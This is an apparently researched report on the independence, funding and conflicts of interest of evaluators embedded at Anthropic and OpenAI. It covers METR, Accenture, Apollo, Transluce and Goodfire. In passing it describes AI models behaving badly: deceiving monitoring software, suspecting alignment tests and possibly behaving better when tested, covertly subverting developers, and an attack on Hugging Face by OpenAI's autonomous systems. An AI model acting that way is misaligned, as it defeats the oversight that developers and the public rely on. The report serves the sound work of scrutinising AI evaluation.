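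METR uses a lot of Anthropic's product, and it describes the free tokens it receives from developers as "significant". Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that the ones METR accepts are worth millions of dollars. The objection is partly fair. The tokens cost the developer much less than the list price, and METR cannot pay salaries with them, but a developer could delay METR's research by withdrawing them. METR could answer much of the objection by publishing every year how much the tokens from each company were worth. Tokens for testing a company's own models also raise less concern than tokens for METR's general research, since an evaluator has to use the product to test it.

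Gyges also describes a less direct connection between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Gyges writes that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Its former chief executive Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient, but METR recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but admits to having no proof.

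The gap in METR's donation rule matters more than the suspicion about RAND that exposed it. METR bans donations from employees of frontier companies. As worded, the ban doesn't cover investors or former employees, whom Transluce's definition also omits, or a foundation whose wealth depends partly on Anthropic's value. How much influence such a donor could have depends on the size of the donor's stake, the share of the donor's wealth it represents, and how much of METR's budget the donor provides. Ten million dollars is about a seventh of the commitments METR announced in August, which is enough for a reader to want to know the size of the stake and its share of the donor's wealth.

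An indirect donor still threatens METR's independence less than a paying client would. Coefficient's funders cannot remove METR from Anthropic's offices, and their worry about AI may outweigh their financial interest, as with Transluce's donors. METR could ask its large donors about their holdings in AI companies and publish the answers.

### Friends, numbers and the exit door

Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also houses some staff of AI developers. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, since auditing rules would generally treat auditors as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were examining, or if their managers had that sort of history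 with the client's managers.

METR's disclosure is honest but too general for a reader to apply this test. It doesn't reveal whether METR's leaders or any of the six people at Anthropic have close friends there. METR gave more detail in November, when it disclosed that one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. It has also promised to disclose any conflict that it cannot mitigate, but readers depend on its judgement about what to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely held. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This would be cheap and would let METR keep the names of people's friends and partners private.

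METR is also small compared with Anthropic, which employs thousands. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees for METR and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them evaluate models directly. That doubt seems exaggerated, since METR's website now lists 27 technical staff, several of whom have written evaluations. A small team can answer a narrow question, as two and a half people did in the November assessment. But it couldn't do everything Amodei described: verify Anthropic's adherence to all its safety practices, report incidents and assess its training as it happens. Six people would have to choose what to look at, and would depend on Anthropic's employees to tell them about much of the rest. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point to TechCrunch, that access has to come with expertise and with tests that others can repeat.

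Anthropic can end the arrangement, and Gyges expects METR's staff to understand that Anthropic could remove them if they caused trouble. METR can do less about this objection than about any other. Refusing payment doesn't help, since METR still depends on Anthropic for access. An expelled evaluator could publish the reason, and Anthropic would look bad after promising the access so publicly, but Anthropic could instead quietly let the arrangement lapse. METR has not been timid so far, but it has had embedded access for only a few weeks, and its two harshest findings about Anthropic's risk reports came from work that started before it had that access.

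### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with banking has a sound basis. Supervisors from the regulator work in the offices of large banks, where they see confidential records and talk to staff, and this has not made the banks unmanageable. The comparison is an answer to the objection that a company cannot let outsiders into its daily work.

Gyges attacks the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government. A bank has to admit them and cannot replace them. The regulator can order the bank to fix serious violations and can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. METR's staff work for a charity that Anthropic chose. They can publish what they find, subject to redaction, but they cannot make Anthropic act on it. Gyges also accuses Amodei of lying to sabotage real regulation, but gives no direct evidence of that motive, only the argument that nobody could sincerely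 believe the comparison.

METR never asked for the comparison. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement from before the embedding, said that METR had not meant to claim it was auditing anyone or providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges thinks METR should have corrected Amodei publicly, and a short reminder of that earlier statement would have helped. METR also discloses more to the public than American bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are confidential by law. It publishes its conclusions and lists the kinds of evidence it has had to leave out.

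Banking also has settled rules, such as minimum capital requirements, so a supervisor can show that a bank has broken them. Nobody has written equivalent rules for how fast a company may let AI improve AI, or for how well it must understand a model before it trains the next one. Legal powers alone would therefore not let METR supervise AI companies the way examiners supervise banks.

Some of what is missing would not need new legislation. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk report but had not done so for the August report. A reviewer chosen by the Trust would owe less to the executives whose decisions were under review. Mowshowitz also endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then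 read the evidence that METR had to leave out and ask someone outside Anthropic whether it supports METR's conclusions.

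## Accenture's paid evaluation of Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four weeks before it announced METR's access, Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy with about 784,000 employees, as its first embedded evaluator. The work is similar to METR's, but Anthropic pays Accenture for it directly, although Anthropic would prefer another source of funding. Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's models and is one of Anthropic's biggest customers.

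### The agreement

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developer intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees. Anthropic also expects Accenture to draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI.

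Before Accenture bought it, the British company Faculty had done safety work with OpenAI and Anthropic and had helped the UK's AI Security Institute assess general-purpose models, according to AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities*. Accenture (2026) announced in March that more than 400 Faculty staff had joined it when the purchase went through. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer.

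Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds the two sums in its headline. The money could go on staff, software and computing as well as fees, so we can't tell from these totals how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. But each company's investment averages at least $200 million a year, which is a lot for this field. By comparison, METR gathered commitments of about $71 million over six months.

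Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would rather use pooled or government funding and is paying directly because neither exists yet. That is a fair reason to start this way but a weaker one to continue for five years, since a company with $1 billion to spend could help set up a pool. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had published a design for such a pool more than a year earlier, in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

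### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture may have more to gain from selling Anthropic's Claude models than from evaluating them. In December 2025 the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice with its own teams, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic (2025) also announced a joint product to help chief information officers introduce its programming tool, Claude Code, and measure the benefits. The companies were developing other joint offerings for sectors such as banking and health care, and both planned to invest in a Claude Center of Excellence inside Accenture.

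Accenture is also Anthropic's customer. It planned to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of its own developers, which Anthropic's chief executive called the company's largest deployment. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. In conformity assessment, a customer is a second party, so Accenture cannot be a third party to Anthropic, regardless of the terms of their evaluation contract.

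The companies have also launched a security platform called Cyber.AI, which Accenture advertises alongside its "ready-made bench of Claude experts". If Faculty found that users could easily talk Claude out of its safeguards against hacking, the finding might alarm the customers to whom Accenture is selling this Claude-based product.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less dependent on Claude, because it could help a client that lost faith in Claude move to an OpenAI model. It would still lose business if clients lost faith in AI generally.

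Neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have published rules separating Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude. Readers would want to know whether the evaluators' bonuses depend on Accenture's sales, whether a sales manager can see a draft finding, and who can overrule the lead evaluator. Warner's two jobs make a clean separation difficult at the top, because he heads the business that evaluates Claude and also helps set the technology strategy of Accenture, which has committed heavily to Claude.

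Accountants tightened their rules on such ties after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had belonged to the same group as Accenture until 2000. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a listed company's auditor from selling it certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial information systems and running its internal audit. The company's audit committee must approve most other services in advance. EU law also caps the fees for permitted extra services to listed companies, banks and insurers at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

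Those limits cover services that an auditor sells to its client, but Accenture earns much of its Claude income from other businesses. IESBA's international code for accountants has a more relevant rule on close business relationships. Its examples include distributing an audit client's products, and combining the firm's product with the client's and marketing the package under both names. The code forbids such a relationship unless it is insignificant and any financial interest in it is immaterial. An audit firm can usually buy a client's goods on ordinary terms, so Accenture's own use of Claude Code might be acceptable. The joint product for chief information officers is almost exactly the kind of combined product the code forbids. The rule would bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic's accounts, but it does not apply to evaluations of Anthropic's models.

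Accenture would also fail the AI Evaluator Forum's September test, which excludes evaluators that have other significant business with a frontier company. It is less clear whether Accenture is operationally independent, as Anthropic says its evaluators should be. Accenture could survive without Anthropic, but tens of thousands of its programmers would have to change tools.

### How payment rewards leniency

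Some laws ban contingent fees for AI auditors, but even an evaluator on a flat fee has reasons to be lenient.

One reason is that the developer chooses the evaluator. Suppose five firms honestly disagree about how worrying a set of test results is. The developer hires one, dislikes its report, and hires another the following year. After a few rounds, the firm with the contract will probably be one of the least worried, even though none of the five has changed its mind or softened a finding. Firms that want the work will also notice that it tends to go to less worried evaluators.

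The prospect of repeat business puts pressure on an evaluator that already has the contract. If it charges $4 million a year and hopes for five renewals, an unwelcome report puts $20 million at risk. A long contract that the developer cannot cancel would remove most of this pressure until the last year or two. Anthropic's five-year plan could provide that protection if the contract commits Anthropic to it, but an expectation of investing is not a commitment. An unwelcome report would also put Accenture's partnership to sell Claude at risk.

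Losing access also harms an evaluator, because its staff can no longer test unreleased models or read internal documents. They fall behind, and other clients have less reason to hire the evaluator.

A developer that is about to deploy a model on its own computer systems has good reason to want a strict evaluator, because it needs to know whether the model will misbehave. It has more reason to want a lenient one when the report is meant to reassure a regulator, an insurer or the public. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to serve both purposes, by finding the company's blind spots and by giving the public a better account of the risks. Koivula and Tlaie point to research on financial auditing, where incentives for leniency have systematically biased findings in management's favour.

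### Fee dependence in a small market

An evaluator with many customers can risk offending one of them, and audit regulators apply this idea by setting thresholds for the share of a firm's fee income that comes from one client. In the UK, a firm may not audit a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10 per cent of its fee income, or an unlisted one that regularly supplies more than 15 per cent. IESBA's code is milder, with a threshold of 15 per cent for listed companies and others of public interest. After two consecutive years above the threshold, the audit firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues an opinion. After five years it must normally step down.

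Calder Assurance, an invented AI evaluator, earns $20 million a year from these clients:

| Client | Annual fees | Share of income | Over 10%? | Over 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $7.0 million | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Developer B | $4.0 million | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Developer C | $2.4 million | 12% | Yes | No |
| Developer D | $1.6 million | 8% | No | No |
| Twenty smaller businesses | $5.0 million in total | 1.25% each | No | No |

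If Calder had to obey a 15 per cent limit, it would first drop developers A and B. Its income would fall to $9 million, raising developer C's share to 27 per cent and developer D's to 18 per cent and putting both over the limit. Dropping C would raise D's share to 24 per cent, so Calder would have to drop D too. It would be left with the twenty small businesses and no frontier developer. A 10 per cent limit would have the same result.

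Calder could try to grow instead. To keep developer A's $7 million within 15 per cent of its total income, it would need to earn about $47 million, which means tripling what it earns from everyone else. To keep A within 10 per cent, it would need $70 million. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15 per cent limit and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit, and it would be hard to find seven willing to hire the same evaluator.

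Accenture as a whole has no such difficulty, because its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year and even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 per cent of that. For Faculty the same sum would be very large, about $500,000 for each of the 400 people who joined Accenture with it. In its code, IESBA tells audit firms to consider how far a single office or partner depends on a client, and AI evaluators should do the same. Accenture's thousands of other customers will not make a Faculty manager feel independent if the manager's whole team works on Anthropic.

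The rules on fee dependence and the rules on consulting favour different kinds of evaluator. Fee thresholds favour very large firms, which are the most likely to sell a developer's products. Small specialists can avoid consulting, but they may depend on two or three developers for their income. If Calder started AI consulting to attract other customers, developer A's share of its income would fall, but Calder would then have the same kind of conflict as Accenture. For the next few years, IESBA's approach seems better suited to AI than a ban. An evaluator above the threshold would publish its dependence and have an outsider review its work, and would step down only if the dependence lasted.

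### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. They compare this with what large American companies pay their auditors. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

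The plan's great merit is that a developer could no longer choose its evaluator. Cost is a minor obstacle, since Anthropic's planned investment is several times the suggested contribution. But companies can leave a voluntary pool. If a company that supplies a third of the money threatens to quit after a harsh report, the fund is in the same position as Calder. The formula could also undercharge a developer that rents its computers, because rent is not capital spending.

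Developers could not withdraw from a compulsory levy. A public authority would charge each developer, and an administrator would assign a qualified evaluator to each job and pay a set fee. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly under a similar arrangement, although inspectors were also rechecking their readings. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse could act as the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues look for ways to make evaluators financially independent of developers "without being a taxpayer burden", and discuss intermediaries that would distribute the money among qualified evaluators.

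Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gets most of its budget from fees charged to the companies it regulates. However, a plant cannot choose its inspector or withhold the fee because it dislikes a report.

A levy can fail if companies can choose who collects it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, was funded by their fees, and a bank could change regulators by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to that office in 2007. Congress abolished the office three years later, after several of the institutions it supervised had collapsed. AI developers could shop around in the same way if several bodies competed to license or assign evaluators. Legislators also have to create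 the levy. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the board was never created.

Governments could instead employ evaluators or hire them on contract, using general taxation, so that the developer would have no control over the fee. But a government may want a national company to beat its foreign rivals, or may already use the model itself. A new administration can also cut the budget, and taxpayers would be paying to check some of the world's richest companies. Publicly funded evaluators can still have other ties, as Faculty does through its work with both Anthropic and the British institute.

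Donors pay for METR and many other nonprofit evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale needed. Curi (2026) also reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, and an official who distrusts that movement may ignore a sound report because of who paid for it. Donors' staff can have ties to developers too. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now runs an organisation called Guidelight.

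Insurers would be attractive payers because they lose money when a reassuring report turns out to be wrong. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began as an association that both inspected and insured boilers, which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge AI companies less if they underwent credible evaluations. A discount alone would let the developer choose the evaluator, so it would be better for the insurer to hire the evaluator.

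Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI risks are harder to insure because they may be global, and that the scheme needs laws making developers liable for harm. An insurer also has little financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit. If the most it can pay is $500 million, it loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one.

Business customers could share the cost of evaluations through subscriptions, but each would be tempted to let the others pay, since a published report is just as useful to a company that contributed nothing. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until about 1970, then began charging the companies they rated. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy to share a rating without paying. Customers also care more about whether a model does their work reliably than about whether it could help a stranger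 build a weapon.

### The case for a commercial evaluator

Most of these schemes did not exist in September 2026, so Anthropic could not have used them. Commercial evaluators also have some advantages over nonprofits, most clearly capacity. Faculty brought more than 400 people to Accenture, while METR lists 27 technical staff. Most of Accenture's other employees know nothing about testing frontier models, but a company that size can train people, buy computing power and keep teams in several developers' offices at once. Steady fees would also let it hire for the long term without waiting for grants.

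Liability is a more doubtful advantage. A client can sue a large company over careless work, and the company has the assets or insurance to pay. But if Accenture owes a legal duty only to Anthropic, people harmed by a model that Accenture wrongly called safe might have no claim against it. Anthropic is unlikely to sue over a report that was too favorable. Accenture would have a much stronger reason to be careful if the contract let regulators or insurers rely on the report and sue for negligence.

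Professional rules help where they exist, but Accenture is a consultancy, so the rules for company auditors do not cover its evaluators. AI evaluation has no equivalent rules yet. Accenture could adopt the parts of the auditing rules that matter most here by not tying evaluators' pay to Claude sales, keeping evaluators out of the business group's reporting line and publishing the evaluation fee.

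METR and Accenture both have people inside Anthropic, which gives readers a chance to see what difference payment makes. If the two examine the same model with similar access and Accenture regularly finds less to worry about, Anthropic's money will be one plausible reason. Readers can make that comparison only if both evaluators publish their findings, and it is unclear which of Accenture's will be public.

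## OpenAI's four outside assessors and the dismissed researchers

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose evaluators would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI calls them assessors. They were to be given much more access than OpenAI's outside testers usually got, and Apollo and Transluce are allowed to tell the public how OpenAI limited their work. But OpenAI decides which systems they examine and, to a large extent, which employees they talk to. Five weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators.

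### OpenAI's earlier contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms outsiders had worked under until then. OpenAI offered all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models, and some declined. No compensation depended on the results.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which few developers do. One clause allows testers to publish their work for research or education if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, anything a tester discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract. A tester therefore could not freely tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report.

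If a tester finds that an unreleased model can deceive the software monitoring it, and OpenAI shelves the model, the system has worked, but the public may never hear about the danger because the model's outputs remain confidential. Another excerpt, which seems to come from a different form of contract, is milder. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval. Two years is a long wait in this field, though, and a tester who worked on an early version cannot assume that the public version behaves the same way.

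OpenAI said that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds. METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular all published reports on OpenAI's models after such a review, so OpenAI did not use its power to block every report. But readers cannot tell which passages, if any, it refused to approve.

Some of this outside work was meant to be a review of OpenAI's testing rather than a separate test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outsiders reviewed the method and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Readers can therefore judge how OpenAI treated the advice, although the reviewers depended on OpenAI's experiments for their evidence.

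OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, asks evaluators to state what claim they tested, how they set up the model and what might have distorted the result. It covers the validity of tests but not payment or publication rights, though one of its examples shows why access matters. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities, and the model still answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with none in the control samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have found the result reassuring and had no evidence of this suspicion.

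### From the pledge to the agreements

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), this followed a similar promise by Anthropic and alarm over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

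Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests can also miss gaps in the company's monitoring and procedures, and what a model does while the company uses it internally. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo proposes giving evaluators access equivalent to an employee's throughout development.

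OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted them to examine its safety cases first. A safety case is a structured argument, made up of specific claims that evidence can test, that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training had rewarded deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Time for repairs makes sense when a report describes a working method of bypassing a safeguard, but it needs a deadline, because otherwise a developer could prevent publication by never finishing the repair.

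Two people told Reuters that in negotiations Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). They said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once.

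Such a ban would protect secrets but greatly reduce independence. An evaluator confined to one developer has no other developer to evaluate if it loses access, and it cannot compare practices across companies. OpenAI did not apply such a ban to whole organisations, since it signed with METR a month after Anthropic announced METR's access there.

OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. That is an improvement on the written approval in its 2025 contracts. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and what to publish, but that it approves reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

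### What each organisation will do

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations, which have quite different jobs, and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

| Evaluator | Question | Duration | Access | Main audience | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | The public | Two reports, after OpenAI requests any redactions |
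| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | A continuing collaboration | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | A first phase covering that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, to follow | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | OpenAI and the public | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
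| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | The public and a board committee | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so it is a natural place to look for bad behavior. OpenAI chose the run that METR examines, but METR, which takes no money from AI companies, sets its own priorities within that run and decides how to search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Because OpenAI chose its largest run to date, METR's readers have less reason to suspect that OpenAI picked an easy case, but they will learn little about its other runs.

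Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of an evaluator's terms. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for this pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic provided 38 per cent of Transluce's 2025 revenue. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

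OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has to protect its secrets, but this power would also let it turn away a known critic, and it is odd for the company under examination to judge its examiners' conflicts. Transluce could reduce the problem by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the reason given for each.

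If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. Direct access to the committee meets one of the demands in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, that evaluators should be able to speak to the board. These arrangements make it harder for OpenAI's management to hide a bad finding from the people who oversee it.

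Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model. If the internal model deceived its users in one test out of ten and the released models almost never did, Transluce could publish only the result for the released models. Its report would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a description of OpenAI's models in general. Apollo argued for embedding partly because models can do serious damage inside the company before they are released, so the restriction covers some of the most important evidence.

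### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would assess four claims by OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would be able to detect it.

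Apollo largely wrote the questions itself. Six weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had listed almost the same four claims and stated that every developer must be able to make them with confidence. This is good evidence that Apollo chose what to ask independently. Apollo's wider principles also call for evaluators to publicly verify or refute a developer's safety claims. This gives evaluators a definite target, but they may overlook dangers that none of the claims cover.

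Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI to test the company's methods for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Those methods may now be part of what Apollo is assessing, and people usually dislike finding fault with something they helped to develop. Apollo keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of its evaluations of that developer, but this rule does not cover researchers who have written papers with the people they are evaluating.

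Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. It may also list the questions it could not assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

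The agreement treats conversations differently from documents. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for two days during training. Apollo first checks the monitoring records, and if they show the gap, it can report it. If Apollo has no access to the records, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not publish the account.

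A formal attestation from the company can correct details that an employee misremembered or an evaluator misunderstood. It also commits the company, which would have a hard time explaining a false statement to a court or regulator later. But Apollo has to reveal what it heard in order to ask for an attestation. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. Apollo can avoid this by finding the evidence itself, but only if its access is broad enough. Narrow access therefore also makes it riskier for employees to act as sources.

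### Reading a report written under these terms

The sentences in the first column of this table are invented, but Apollo's agreement would allow it to publish all of them.

| Sentence in the report | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no attempted subversion in 40,000 records of internal use." | Attempts were rare or well hidden in the records Apollo searched | Who chose the records, and whether others are similar |
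| "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement that bears on this claim." | An employee told Apollo something relevant that it could not establish independently | Whether the statement was true, and whether it was damaging |
| "Redactions removed most of our evidence but do not change our conclusion." | Apollo saw the evidence and stands by its judgement | Whether another competent evaluator would agree |
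| "We could not assess earlier training runs." | The conclusion does not cover those runs | What happened in them |

The first sentence sounds the most reassuring but needs the most care. If Apollo drew the 40,000 records at random and would have recognised any attempt, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about three in 40,000. That would still allow up to 750 attempts in ten million uses. If OpenAI picked the records, the calculation is invalid, because the sample may differ from the records left out.

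A refusal to attest is mild evidence of bad news. OpenAI has an incentive to confirm statements that make it look good, so the statements it refuses to confirm probably reflect worse on it than average. It might also refuse because a statement is false or would reveal a trade secret. Eight refusals about the same monitor are much stronger evidence than one.

Narrow access weakens a report that finds no problem more than one that finds a problem. One clear example of training that rewarded subversion would refute the first of the four claims, even if Apollo had examined only a small part of the training. To confirm the claim, Apollo would need to examine all the training that might have mattered.

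The agreement lets Apollo describe the limits of its assessment, but this helps only people who read the description. A headline such as "Apollo finds no scheming at OpenAI" would omit those limits. Apollo could put the main limits in the same sentence as its conclusion, and OpenAI could agree to quote the two together.

### Goodfire's different audience

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. At OpenAI it will monitor training runs, find faults and work on alignment. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, and it will publish some of what it learns.

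Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks it looks much like contract work. That seems right, because Goodfire is giving OpenAI skills and tools. The Frontier Model Forum would class this as supplementing the company's work. OpenAI has good reason to want accurate answers from Goodfire, because a mistaken diagnosis would leave the fault in its model. Goodfire's work may well prevent more harm than a public report would.

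Goodfire's assessment would be weaker evidence for an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI's models are safe. If Goodfire helps to repair a training run and then judges the model safe, it is partly assessing its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. It also has an interest in showing that its platform works. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company, but the offer also showed it what a good relationship with OpenAI might be worth. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has also invested in Goodfire.

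Four organisations are working inside OpenAI, but only three have the job of reporting their findings to outsiders. The fourth is Goodfire, so counting it as an independent check on the company would be confusing.

### The dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

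The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Someone whose job is to help an evaluator may still send it something that company policy forbids. OpenAI could also have enforced a reasonable policy more strictly against people it found troublesome. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches before they could judge the dismissals. Both sides had strong reasons to present the facts in their own favour, because OpenAI was asking the public to trust its evaluation programme and the researchers were defending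 their reputations.

Korbak's dismissal matters to evaluators because of his role, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. NPR reported that he had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Other employees know that a colleague in that role was dismissed and that he says it was because he communicated with METR. Unless they also know exactly what he did wrong, they cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious response is to say as little as possible to any evaluator.

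### Why evaluators need employees who can talk

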